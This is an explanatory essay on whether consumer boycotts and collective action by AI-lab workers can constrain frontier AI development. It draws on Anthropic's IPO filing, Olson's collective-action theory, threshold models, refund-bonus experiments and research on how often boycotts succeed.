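# Can consumer and worker collective action constrain frontier AI development?

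## What can consumers and workers withhold from an AI company?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. The few companies that do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier labs. Some of their customers and employees object to what the labs build or how fast they build it. Customers can join a boycott, an organised refusal to buy from a company until it changes something. Employees can refuse an assignment, protest, quit or strike. All of these are forms of collective action, in which many people act together for a result that none of them could get alone.

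What consumers and workers can achieve depends partly on their leverage, meaning the loss they can impose by withholding their money, work or approval. Customers' leverage over a bakery is easy to see because the bakery depends on what they spend each day. A frontier lab also depends on several other things, only some of which ordinary customers and employees control.

### What a lab needs and who supplies it

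To build its next model, a lab needs researchers and engineers, computing power, capital, customers, data, and governments willing to let it go ahead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, gives the most detailed public account of how one lab gets these things.

Computing power is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The company has also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers such as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and it must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers and staff don't supply computing power, so they cannot withhold it. People who live near a planned data centre sometimes have a say in whether it is built.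 *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 disputes over AI, including one over a proposed $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, Missouri. Residents organised against it, and in October 2024 the town's Board of Aldermen removed data centres from its permitted land uses, which effectively killed the project. But the residents won as voters rather than as consumers or workers, and a developer rejected by one town can try another.

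AI companies raise capital from investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026 and held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, has also filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Once a lab lists its shares, the public can buy them or refuse to, but public shareholders will have limited voting power at Anthropic because its seven co-founders will jointly hold one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

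A boycott works through a lab's customers, and labs differ a good deal in who their customers are. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Google's Gemini and only 5.4% Anthropic's Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic sells mainly to other companies, which brought in about 80% of its revenue, according to a June estimate by the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026). Nearly 2,000 customers pay it $1 million or more a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

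If every non-business customer boycotted Anthropic at once, the company would lose about a fifth of its revenue, or roughly $2.3 billion on the second-quarter figures. Its adjusted operating profit that quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and some other non-cash costs, was 19% of revenue, or about $2.2 billion. If costs stayed the same, the boycott would wipe out that profit. In the third quarter, when the margin was 11% according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would have caused a loss. But Anthropic would not have been in danger of closing. Even with no revenue, its cash could pay for more than five years of computing at the second quarter's rate of spending, though that rate is rising fast and Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX alone to reach $3.1 billion a month. So even a boycott far larger than any campaigner could expect would hurt the company's finances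 and its standing with investors well before it stopped any training.

Business customers could do more damage. Many pay by usage and have no multi-year commitment, so they could leave quickly. But whoever buys the firm's software makes that decision, and an employee who uses Claude at work usually has no subscription to cancel. The employee can press the employer to stop using it, so some consumer campaigns become workplace campaigns.

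Workers can withhold their skilled labour. Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and revenue over the previous year of $6.6 million per employee. That average overstates what one resignation would cost, because models keep bringing in revenue after the people who trained them have left. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites an analysis by Haydn Belfield, who attributed the successes of activists among AI researchers to a shared culture and to bargaining power, which came from high demand for their skills and limited supply. Reis also notes signs that this resistance has weakened in recent years. Anthropic has warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission may leave if they come to feel that the company is not living up to it. But workers have less to withhold as models do more of the work, and Nolan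 (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told the same investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research.

AI companies get training data from many people, most of whom never agreed to supply it. Writers sued Anthropic for training on their books, and in June 2025 a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that using pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. By that judge's reasoning, however, writers cannot keep a book out of training once a lab has bought a copy. Labs also need contract workers to label data, but these workers have far less bargaining power than researchers.

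Of the inputs an AI company needs, consumers and workers have the least direct influence over government permission, which they can affect as voters and petitioners. Drawing on international political economy, Reis argues that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, because the companies add to national power. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War fits that argument. The company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. In this case the government withheld its money as a customer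 to get fewer limits on AI.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two responses to a failing organisation, leaving it (exit) and complaining from within (voice). A ChatGPT subscriber who cancels uses exit, and QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI, asked users to cancel together. A subscriber who stays and writes to the company about a contract uses voice. An employee uses exit by resigning over a project, and voice by staying and signing a letter to the chief executive. Strikers do a little of both, since they withhold their work but keep their claim to the job.

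Exit harms the company immediately but gives it little information about why people left. A manager who sees subscriptions fall cannot tell whether people object to a military contract or have found a cheaper chatbot. Boycott organisers therefore attach a demand, adding voice to exit. Voice is clearer, but it is easy to ignore when no threat backs it.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Washington Monthly cites his point that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may be glad to see their critics leave, and his example of private schools, which drew away the parents who would have pushed hardest for better public ones. Similarly, if the researchers most worried about safety resign from a frontier lab, those who remain could be less worried on average, and management could hear fewer objections. A researcher who resigns to join a rival lab also does not slow the field.

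Anthropic plans to give employees some formal voice through a class of shares that carries votes on certain limited matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees that chooses most of the board, but employees cannot do so without the founders' support.

### Five levels of outcome

Campaigners often say they have won when they mean quite different things. A scale of five levels keeps the meanings apart:

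1. The company makes a statement, for example that it shares the campaigners' concern.
2. The company changes a contract or a product.
3. The company changes one of its own rules, or its position in lobbying.
4. The company delays or cancels a model.
5. Progress slows across the industry.

A change at any of the first four levels counts as a concession if it meets at least part of what the campaigners demanded, but no single company can grant a change at the fifth.

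Winning a small concession from an AI company is weak evidence that campaigners can win a larger one, mostly because larger concessions cost the company more. A statement costs almost nothing, and dropping a contract costs the income from that contract. Delaying a model costs far more, and computing contracts add to the expense. Anthropic must pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would be paying for idle machines for as long as it paused. These fixed bills make a lab more sensitive to lost revenue, which helps campaigners, but they also make a delay harder to afford.

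Competition can keep a campaign that reaches the fourth level from reaching the fifth. If one lab holds back a model, its customers can buy from a rival, whose researchers carry on. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone, and that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but take further steps only if the whole industry did. He also reads the core of its business plan as having AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed at this. A campaign could therefore succeed fully at one lab and barely delay the next breakthrough.

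The levels need not come in order, either. Pi and colleagues, who used a different scale (relief for individuals, changes to a system, changes to policy), found that outcomes did not reliably progress from narrower to broader. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, restricted chats for minors before courts had resolved any of the individual cases. A law or a run of local refusals like Peculiar's might also slow the whole industry even if no lab conceded anything.

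### Did the campaign cause the change?

A company may do what campaigners asked for reasons of its own. Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage, is a good case for considering what evidence would show that a campaign made the difference. Reports of the contract came out in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. On the scale above, this was a success at levels two and three.

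The decision came within about three months of the reports, which is consistent with the company yielding to pressure, but equally consistent with it having already grown tired of the contract. Managers' private statements are better evidence than the press release, because a company that publicly admits to yielding invites more protests. Records of such statements are scarce. Pi and colleagues worked from news reports, official statements and legal documents, and they acknowledge that they could not observe internal responses.

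A company that appears to yield to collective action may instead have acted because a contract was unprofitable, a regulator was about to act, or a competitor had moved first. Character.AI's restriction on minors is hard to credit to any one group because the company faced lawsuits, press coverage and pressure from regulators at about the same time.

The best way to sort these out is to compare similar cases. The ideal comparison for Maven would be a set of military contracts that drew no protest. If companies let those lapse just as often, the petition did little. Maven can also be compared with a protest that failed. Google and Amazon have held a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, since 2021, and hundreds of workers have signed letters and demonstrated against it without ending it. Google workers had used much the same tactics against Maven. One large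 difference is that Google could let the Maven contract run out, whereas the Nimbus contract bars the companies from halting service because of boycott pressure. Fewer workers also took part in the Nimbus protests, so the contract terms may not fully explain the different outcomes. The two cases suggest that employee protest works best where the company can easily meet the workers' demands.

Finally, the change has to last. Two cases would have been scored too high if they had been scored in the week of the announcement. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after public outrage over hate speech and the misuse of private data, but released a new version the next year. Idaho officials agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that had cut disabled people's care budgets, but had not finished doing so by 2026.

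### Use and pace

The campaigns over Maven and Nimbus were about how people use AI. So were most of the successful ones that Pi and colleagues collected, such as the protests that made the British government withdraw an algorithm for grading school exams in 2020. Campaigns about pace instead demand that a lab build more slowly or stop for a time. One example is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026.

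A company can usually meet a demand about how its models are used by giving up one customer or one feature, while continuing to develop them as before. A demand to slow development affects the product that the whole company depends on. Outsiders also have more trouble telling whether the company has complied, because they seldom know when a model would otherwise have been ready. Even when Anthropic's own management made the expensive decision to refuse the Pentagon's terms, the dispute was about use, and the refusal did not commit the company to any delay.

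Only two of the 43 disputes involved demands to slow AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands signed it and it set off a wide debate about regulation, but no lab paused. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause. There were no reports of dialogue from the company. Pi and colleagues recorded both as having a symbolic outcome or none. They say the letter failed because the harms still lay in the future and the demand went against the commercial direction of an entire industry.

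That explanation is plausible, but two cases are little evidence, and the researchers chose their 43 cases for variety and good documentation, so those cases cannot give a success rate. Both efforts may also have failed for a simpler reason. The people who signed the pause letter did not pledge to stop buying or building anything, and the hunger striker had no money or labour that Anthropic needed. Neither case shows what a lab would do if a large share of its customers or researchers withheld their money or labour.

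## Why do people who want the same change fail to act together?

The people who signed the 2023 pause letter may have wanted a pause very much, but that alone gave none of them a good reason to give up money or a job for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group usually won't act on a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Social scientists had mostly assumed that they would, much as one person acts on their own interest.

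### Olson's argument

When a group achieves a common goal, it usually cannot keep the benefit from members who did nothing to help. Economists call such a benefit a public good. If some researchers quit to delay a risky AI model, the colleagues who stayed would be just as safe as those who left. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others, a difficulty known as the free-rider problem.

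Acting together usually gets harder as the group grows. If a goal is worth V to the whole group and costs C to achieve, a member who gets a fraction F of the benefit will pay the whole cost alone only if F × V is greater than C. If five people share a $1,000 benefit equally, each gets $200, and any of them would pay $150 to secure it. If a thousand people share it, each gets $1, and nobody will pay the $150. A large group is also less likely to contain a few members who together gain enough to cover the cost, and it has to spend more on finding its members and settling who pays what. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has been able to live on voluntary contributions, even with the help of patriotism.

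Group size explains inaction better for some goals than for others. Delaying a model takes the same number of refusals whether a thousand people or a billion would benefit, and a larger group is more likely to include a few people who care enough to make the sacrifice. In frontier AI, the bigger problem is that only a few thousand people can refuse to build the models, though almost anyone might benefit from a delay.

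Many of those people say they are worried about humanity rather than themselves. Olson thought this would make no difference in a large group, because a rational altruist would not make a sacrifice too small for anyone to notice, like trying to hold back a flood with a pail. That seems too strong, because a small chance of bringing about a very large benefit can be worth a sacrifice to someone who counts everyone's gain. Whether it is depends on the probability, the size of the benefit and the size of the sacrifice.

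Olson described several ways round the free-rider problem. One is to keep the group small, so that members notice who is helping and can put pressure on those who aren't. Early American unions grew in small workplaces such as print shops and building firms, and reached the large steel and car factories much later. Another is to use selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual takes part, such as cheap insurance for union members or the disapproval of friends. A large organisation can also use social pressure if it is a federation of small groups whose members know each other.

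Unions have also relied on compulsion. Olson reported that over 90% of members would not attend meetings, yet over 90% would vote to make membership compulsory. A 1947 US law required such votes, and unions won 97% of them in its first four years. Olson considered this behavior consistent, because each worker wanted a strong union but preferred that other people attend the meetings.

A research team at a frontier lab is small enough for its members to notice who refuses an assignment, which should make it easier for them to act together. But the largest selective incentive at a lab discourages refusal. Employees who resign before a set period ends lose the shares they were granted.

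### Free riding and lack of assurance

People can fail to act together even if none of them wants to free-ride. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, by the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), separates this problem from free riding with the example of a town where only a dike at least six feet high would stop a flood. The first table shows what each choice is worth to one resident.

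| Prisoner's dilemma | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| Resident doesn't help | 0 | 950 |
| Resident helps | −100 | 900 |

The resident does better by staying home in both columns, so if everyone reasons this way the town floods, although they would all rather have 900 than nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the right column, the resident stays home to save 50 worth of effort by free riding on the neighbours' work, whereas in the left column the resident stays home because working alone would waste 100. So even people who would never knowingly free ride would stay home if each believed that the others would.

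Now suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if every resident agrees to help.

| Assurance game | Others don't all agree | Others all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Resident doesn't agree | 0 | 0 |
| Resident agrees | 0 | 900 |

Residents no longer gain by free riding, because a single refusal stops the dike from being built. They still face a coordination problem, in which people would act if enough others did but cannot be sure that the others will. Everyone agreeing is a stable outcome, but so is nobody agreeing, because a resident who expects even one neighbour to refuse has no reason to go to the town hall.

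To act together, people need what game theorists call common knowledge: everyone must know that the others are willing, know that the others know it, and so on. A private survey showing that most of a lab's staff want to slow down would not create it, because employees who saw the results would not know whether their colleagues had seen them too. Open letters do better, as when *Pacing the Frontier* let AI company employees see that many others shared the concern. But that letter asked the US government to act, so it didn't show how many employees would refuse to work.

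### How one missing person can stop a walkout

People seldom all decide to act at the same time. They watch what others do, and some wait for more people to join than others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He suggested strikes as one application and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI lab, employees whose visas depend on their jobs would probably also have higher thresholds.

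A person's threshold is the number of others who must protest before they will join. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be second, and the protest would end with one participant. The two groups are almost identical, but an observer would probably call the first radical and the second content.

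In the example, people join at each step if their threshold is no higher than the number already acting, and the process stops when no one new joins. Granovetter also applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When thresholds varied little, at most about six people joined. When the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, passed about 12.2, the total jumped to nearly 100, although the average had not changed.

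Friendship does not reliably help people act together. In simulations where people gave extra weight to what their friends did, a crowd that would otherwise all have joined most often stopped after one person. This complicates Olson's hope that social pressure will hold small groups together, since friends who hold back can discourage others from joining.

So turnout is poor evidence of what people want. Fewer Google workers protested against Project Nimbus than against Project Maven, but this doesn't show that workers cared less about Nimbus, because a few missing early joiners could produce the same difference. The model also suggests that organisers should worry most about the second, third and tenth person to sign, and less about persuading the average employee.

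### What a conditional pledge is worth

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if a stated number of people sign it, so nobody has to act before enough others have committed. A strike vote works in a similar way, and companies could make the same kind of pledge to each other to pause frontier AI development.

Suppose that a lab has 1,000 researchers and that it will have to delay a model if 300 of them refuse to work on it. Refusing costs each one c = $500,000 in lost pay. Each has a chance p = 1% of being the deciding person, which means that exactly 299 others refuse. Let V be what the delay is worth to one researcher, including whatever value that researcher puts on other people's safety. Refusing without conditions is worthwhile only if

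p × V > c, so V > $500,000 ÷ 0.01 = $50 million.

Now let the pledge bind only when 300 have signed, and suppose that a signer sees a chance q = 10% of that happening. The signer loses the pay only in that case, so the condition becomes

p × V > q × c, so V > 0.10 × $500,000 ÷ 0.01 = $5 million.

The pledge cuts the required value by 90%. That value is still high for someone thinking only of personal safety, but perhaps not for someone who believes the delay would protect millions of people.

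The result depends heavily on what researchers expect of each other. The two percentages are roughly what one would get if each of the other 999 independently had a 28% chance of signing. If that chance is only 20%, someone who refuses unconditionally has less than one chance in a trillion of making the difference. The conditional pledge still needs a V of only about $1.2 million. It is unlikely to bind, but if it did, it would probably have barely 300 names, and each signer would have a good chance of having been decisive. If the chance is 35%, the pledge is almost certain to bind, nobody's signature is likely to matter, and the required V is about $6 billion with or without the condition. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence each other, but they show that a conditional pledge protects people from sacrificing their pay for nothing and does little to prevent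 free riding.

The free riders in this example are the 700 who don't sign. If the pledge succeeds, they get the same delay and keep their pay, so a researcher who expects 300 others to sign does best by not signing. Everyone may agree that 300 people should sign, and each may hope not to be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that a subgroup large enough to succeed faces a collective action problem of its own.

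Requiring all 1,000 signatures would remove this temptation. Every signer would then be decisive whenever the pledge took effect, so p would equal q and the required value would fall to the lost pay, $500,000. But one loyal employee could keep the pledge from taking effect by refusing to sign. Olson observed that a unanimity rule also gives any holdout extraordinary bargaining power.

### Paying people if the pledge falls short

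Tabarrok's answer to the coordination problem was the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails because too few people sign. *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok's essay for Cato Unbound, gives the example of a good that is worth $100 to each person and costs each $80. If the others don't sign, a signer collects the bonus. If they do, the signer gains $20, whereas refusing would make the contract fail. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. In theory the organiser never pays the bonus, because the promise of it makes everyone sign.

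This holds only if the contract needs every signature and the good is worth more to each person than it costs. With a lower threshold, exactly the required number of people sign in Tabarrok's model, and the rest free ride. Success is also no longer certain when people's valuations are private. In one version of the model, where valuations are spread evenly and the good costs nothing to produce, a profit-seeking organiser sets terms that succeed only about half the time.

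A bonus would still make signing much more attractive to the researchers. If a sponsor promised each signer $50,000 should the pledge fall short, a researcher with a 90% chance of collecting it would need to value the delay at only $500,000, rather than $5 million, to justify signing. But the sponsor could owe almost $15 million if 299 people signed. Some people might also sign only for the bonus and then keep working if the pledge took effect.

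Experiments suggest that refund bonuses help people coordinate over small sums. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, reported the first such test. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, later put students into groups of ten and gave them two minutes to fund projects that were worth more to the group than they cost. If pledges fell short, everyone got their money back. With this refund alone, which is an ordinary assurance contract, the groups funded 43.5% of projects. They funded 60.5% when pledges to failed projects also earned a 20% bonus, and 67.0% when only pledges made in the first minute earned it. Both bonus schemes did significantly better than no bonus, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

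Without a bonus, a failed project fell an average of 86 experimental dollars short of the 300 it needed, and about 22% of the students had given it nothing. With the 20% bonus, the average shortfall was 29 dollars, and about 8% had given nothing. Slow starts were especially damaging without a bonus, because students who saw little early cooperation tended not to contribute later. Granovetter's model would predict this, and it is a reason to aim rewards at the first people to sign.

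In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says refund bonuses "work!" That seems fair for crowdfunding, although the scheme's inventor helped to run the tests. A pledge to refuse work is a much harder case. Students in the tests typically contributed about 60 US cents to a project and risked no retaliation from an employer. Software also collected their money automatically, but it could not make a researcher stop working.

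Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) found in *Signaling Quality* that bonuses can also show that a project is good, because an organiser who expects to fail would be foolish to offer one. By the same reasoning, a sponsor who put up millions for a researchers' pledge would give the researchers some evidence that the pledge could reach its threshold.

### A pledge for AI staff

There is no public record of employees at a frontier lab signing a refusal pledge that binds only when enough colleagues join. The closest proposal, which circulated online in 2026, is for employees to agree in advance to resign if their company crosses certain safety red lines. A third party would hold the signatures, keep the names confidential and tell the employer how many had signed. It might also judge whether the company had crossed a line. Non-profits could offer jobs and visa sponsorship to people who resigned.

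This pledge is conditional on what the company does, regardless of how many people sign, so someone could end up resigning alongside only nine others, with no effect on the model. A minimum number of signers would fix that. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, can keep a report sealed until enough people have named the same person. A similar design could hide researchers' names until 300 had signed, to protect them from retaliation. A published count would still be useful, since people who cannot see progress may assume there is none.

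Even with a threshold, signers would still have to define the red lines. The company can argue that it has not crossed a vague line, and it can work around a precise one. Lines drawn only at extreme behaviour might come too late to matter, while a threat to give up millions of dollars in shares over a minor breach would not be believable. A promise to resign is also probably unenforceable, so the pledge would depend largely on the signers' reputations with each other.

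### Why anyone joins a boycott

Customers have far less to lose than researchers, but each also has far less influence. Suppose that giving up a chatbot is a $50 inconvenience for one customer and has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the company's decision. By the same formula, that customer would have to value the change at over $50 million for giving it up to be worthwhile, the same threshold as for the researcher who refuses without conditions.

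*The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003) describes boycotts as having both a free-rider problem and a small-agent problem. The small-agent problem is that one customer's purchases are too small to affect the company, so even a customer who can't rely on others to act has little reason to join. Yet people do join boycotts, so they must get something from joining besides a chance of changing the company.

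Guilt may help explain why some people cancel, since they may feel bad about continuing to pay a company they condemn. Olson noted that guilt can work as a selective incentive because it affects only those who fail to do their part. He would not rely on it to explain his own cases, however, because nobody can prove what moved a person to act.

Self-image also affects whether people take part. Klein, Smith and John (2004) studied a real boycott and found that four factors predicted participation: the desire to make a difference, the scope for feeling better about oneself, the arguments people saw against boycotting, and how much they would miss the product.

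People may also overestimate their influence. Someone who thinks cancelling has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, when the true chance is one in a million, will join for a benefit a thousand times smaller than if they knew the true chance. A study of comments on an online boycott petition, summarised in Faunalytics' *What Motivates Consumers To Participate In Boycotts*, found that signers cited anger, moral reasons and a belief that consumers could affect the company. Those comments came only from people who had pledged to join, so they cannot show whether people who stayed out were less angry or less hopeful of having an effect.

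These motives can lead people to join a boycott that Olson's theory predicts they would skip, but they reward people for taking part whether or not the company changes. Someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to a rival lab's chatbot the same afternoon may feel just as good as someone who gives up chatbots altogether.

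## How often do consumer boycotts change what companies do?

About one in four US boycotts prominent enough to be covered by a national newspaper has won some kind of concession from the company. That estimate comes largely from research by the management scholar Brayden King and others who built on it. It includes promises as well as actions, and it excludes boycotts that those newspapers didn't cover.

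### Where the one-in-four figure comes from

McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, found that 23% of companies conceded in a sample of 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007. They cite similar rates for two earlier samples. The rate was 26% in a sample that Monroe Friedman published in 1985, and 28% in the sample from King (2008), *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, which covers boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. King's sample and McDonnell and Werner's draw on nearly the same years and newspapers, so the close agreement among the three rates is less impressive than it looks.

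King counted a concession when a company recognised the boycotters' demands and publicly said it would conform to them. A promise counted even if the company later broke it, and a small change counted as much as a large one. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on a tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which costs a carmaker very little, and announced a 35% increase in its minority-spending budget.

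Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, and coverage had more effect on companies whose reputation had already declined. King argues that boycotters influence a company mainly through the press, and that an earlier fall in sales or reputation makes the company easier to influence. But reporters may pay more attention to boycotts that already look likely to win, so the effect of coverage is probably smaller than the association suggests.

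Boycotts that newspapers never reported are a bigger problem, because they are missing from the data. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, acknowledges this gap and argues that a boycott nobody notices has little chance of affecting its target anyway. That is a fair defence for a study of how coverage works, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to start a boycott, who cannot know in advance whether any newspaper will mention it. If newspapers reported half of all boycotts and the rest all failed, the overall success rate would be about 12%. If they reported one in ten, it would be 2.5%. The data also omit companies that quietly gave in to a threat before anyone announced a boycott, which makes the success rate look too low.

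### Reputation and share prices

King's 2011 study measured the effect of 133 boycotts, against 189 targets, on companies' share prices. For each company, King used the previous 239 days of trading to predict how its shares would normally move with the market, then compared the prediction with what happened on the day of the boycott's announcement and the day after. On average, the shares fell 0.46% more than expected, which would be $46 million for a company worth $10 billion.

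The Kellogg School's press summary, *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), reported that a boycotted company's share price fell "nearly 1 percent" for each day of national coverage, though it also gives the figure as 0.7%. King's paper supports a narrower claim, that when a new article appeared, the shares did 0.63 percentage points worse for each earlier article. For a boycott with average past coverage, King's model predicts that another day of news would accompany a slight rise of 0.37%. Only the few boycotts that stayed in the news did serious damage. About 70% of the boycotts in McDonnell and Werner's sample appeared in the news only once.

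Boycotts sponsored by large organisations received follow-up coverage at more than ten times the rate of those started by informal groups, and a celebrity's support nearly quadrupled the rate. Neither kind of support made a detectable difference to the target's share price when the boycott began. Large companies lost more at that point, while those with plenty of spare cash or a high place in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies lost less. But the most admired companies later attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones.

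Share prices reflect what investors expect a boycott to cost, and investors can be wrong. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young left Spotify over COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and many listeners called for a boycott. Spotify's shares fell 12% at about the same time, reducing its market value by more than $2 billion, and the press largely blamed the controversy. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Rejoinder*, examined card payments by a panel of 1.56 million Americans and found no effect on the number of paying subscribers or on revenue in the eight weeks after the scandal.

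King said in *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), from Northwestern University's research institute IPR, that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. He said the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it gets. People who say they have joined a boycott may not have changed what they buy. In one analysis that King described in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019), self-declared boycotters bought as much from the company as people who did not support the boycott.

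Damage to reputation therefore seems to explain most concessions better than lost sales do. The evidence for this is partly indirect. The newspaper studies measured coverage, share prices and concessions, but not sales in those boycotts, so some of the companies that conceded may also have been losing customers.

### What companies do instead of conceding

A boycotted company can try to repair its reputation without conceding anything to the boycotters. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and tracked the targets' public claims about good works such as charity or environmental protection. Companies made significantly more of these claims after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott got more coverage, when the company had a higher reputation, and when it had made many such claims before. But companies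 with both a high reputation and a long record of good works were less likely to respond at all, apparently because they felt safe.

Unlike a concession, which admits that the critics had a point, these claims dilute bad publicity without addressing the complaint, so they do little for campaigners. A chemical company that responds to a pollution boycott by announcing a gift to a children's hospital has not reached even the lowest level of concession, unless someone had asked for the gift.

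Boycotts can also affect a company's relationships with politicians. McDonnell and Werner matched 203 boycotted companies with 203 others of similar size, industry and standing, and compared their political donations in the quarters before and after the boycott. Relative to the matched companies, the boycotted companies cut their donations by about 1.6%. The share of donations that politicians returned rose by 1.6 percentage points, roughly doubling. This increase appeared only when more than one article had covered the boycott, and companies that conceded were no less likely to have their donations returned.

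The refunds are good evidence that politicians notice boycotts, since candidates rarely return money. But the effect on political influence is small. A company that gave $100,000 a quarter would have held back $1,600. McDonnell and Werner expect a larger effect when campaigners target donations directly. That is plausible but untested in their data, because only one of the 213 boycotts did so.

### What people actually buy

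Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, studied how customers' spending changes when companies take controversial stances on social issues. They used purchase records from a payment card company that handles about a fifth of US consumption. They identified 116 such stances and used cardholders' donations to charities and political groups to infer who would agree with each one. They combined each company's past sales with those of thousands of other companies to estimate what it would have sold if it had not taken the stance.

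In the month after a company took a widely known stance, opponents cut their spending there by 12% and supporters raised theirs by 19%. Both effects shrank over time but were still detectable a year later. So people act on their values when they shop, more than King's account would suggest, but the two effects partly cancel out. If those percentages applied to all of a company's customers, its revenue would fall only if opponents accounted for at least 1.6 times as much of its sales as supporters. On average, revenue rose. However, companies tend to choose stances that their own customers like, so the average is a weaker guide to what happens when a company gets into a controversy unintentionally.

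In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin American food brand Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) measured the combined effect in household purchase data. The panel had 33,486 households that bought Goya (Kellogg Insight, *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, 2023). Sales rose by 22% over the next two weeks, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. Latino households, the brand's most valuable customers, did not buy less. The increase was gone after three weeks. People following the news would have expected sales to fall, because more than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott.

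The economists Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers"*, doubt that this case generalizes well. Unanue had announced a large food donation at the same event, which may have pleased Latino shoppers, and Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with Goya products, which worked like free advertising. They also argue that sales may be the wrong test, since the boycotters probably wanted Goya to discipline its chief executive, and the board voted to censure Unanue less than six months later. But the board voted in January 2021, after Unanue had publicly disputed the presidential election result, so the boycott may have had little influence on the decision.

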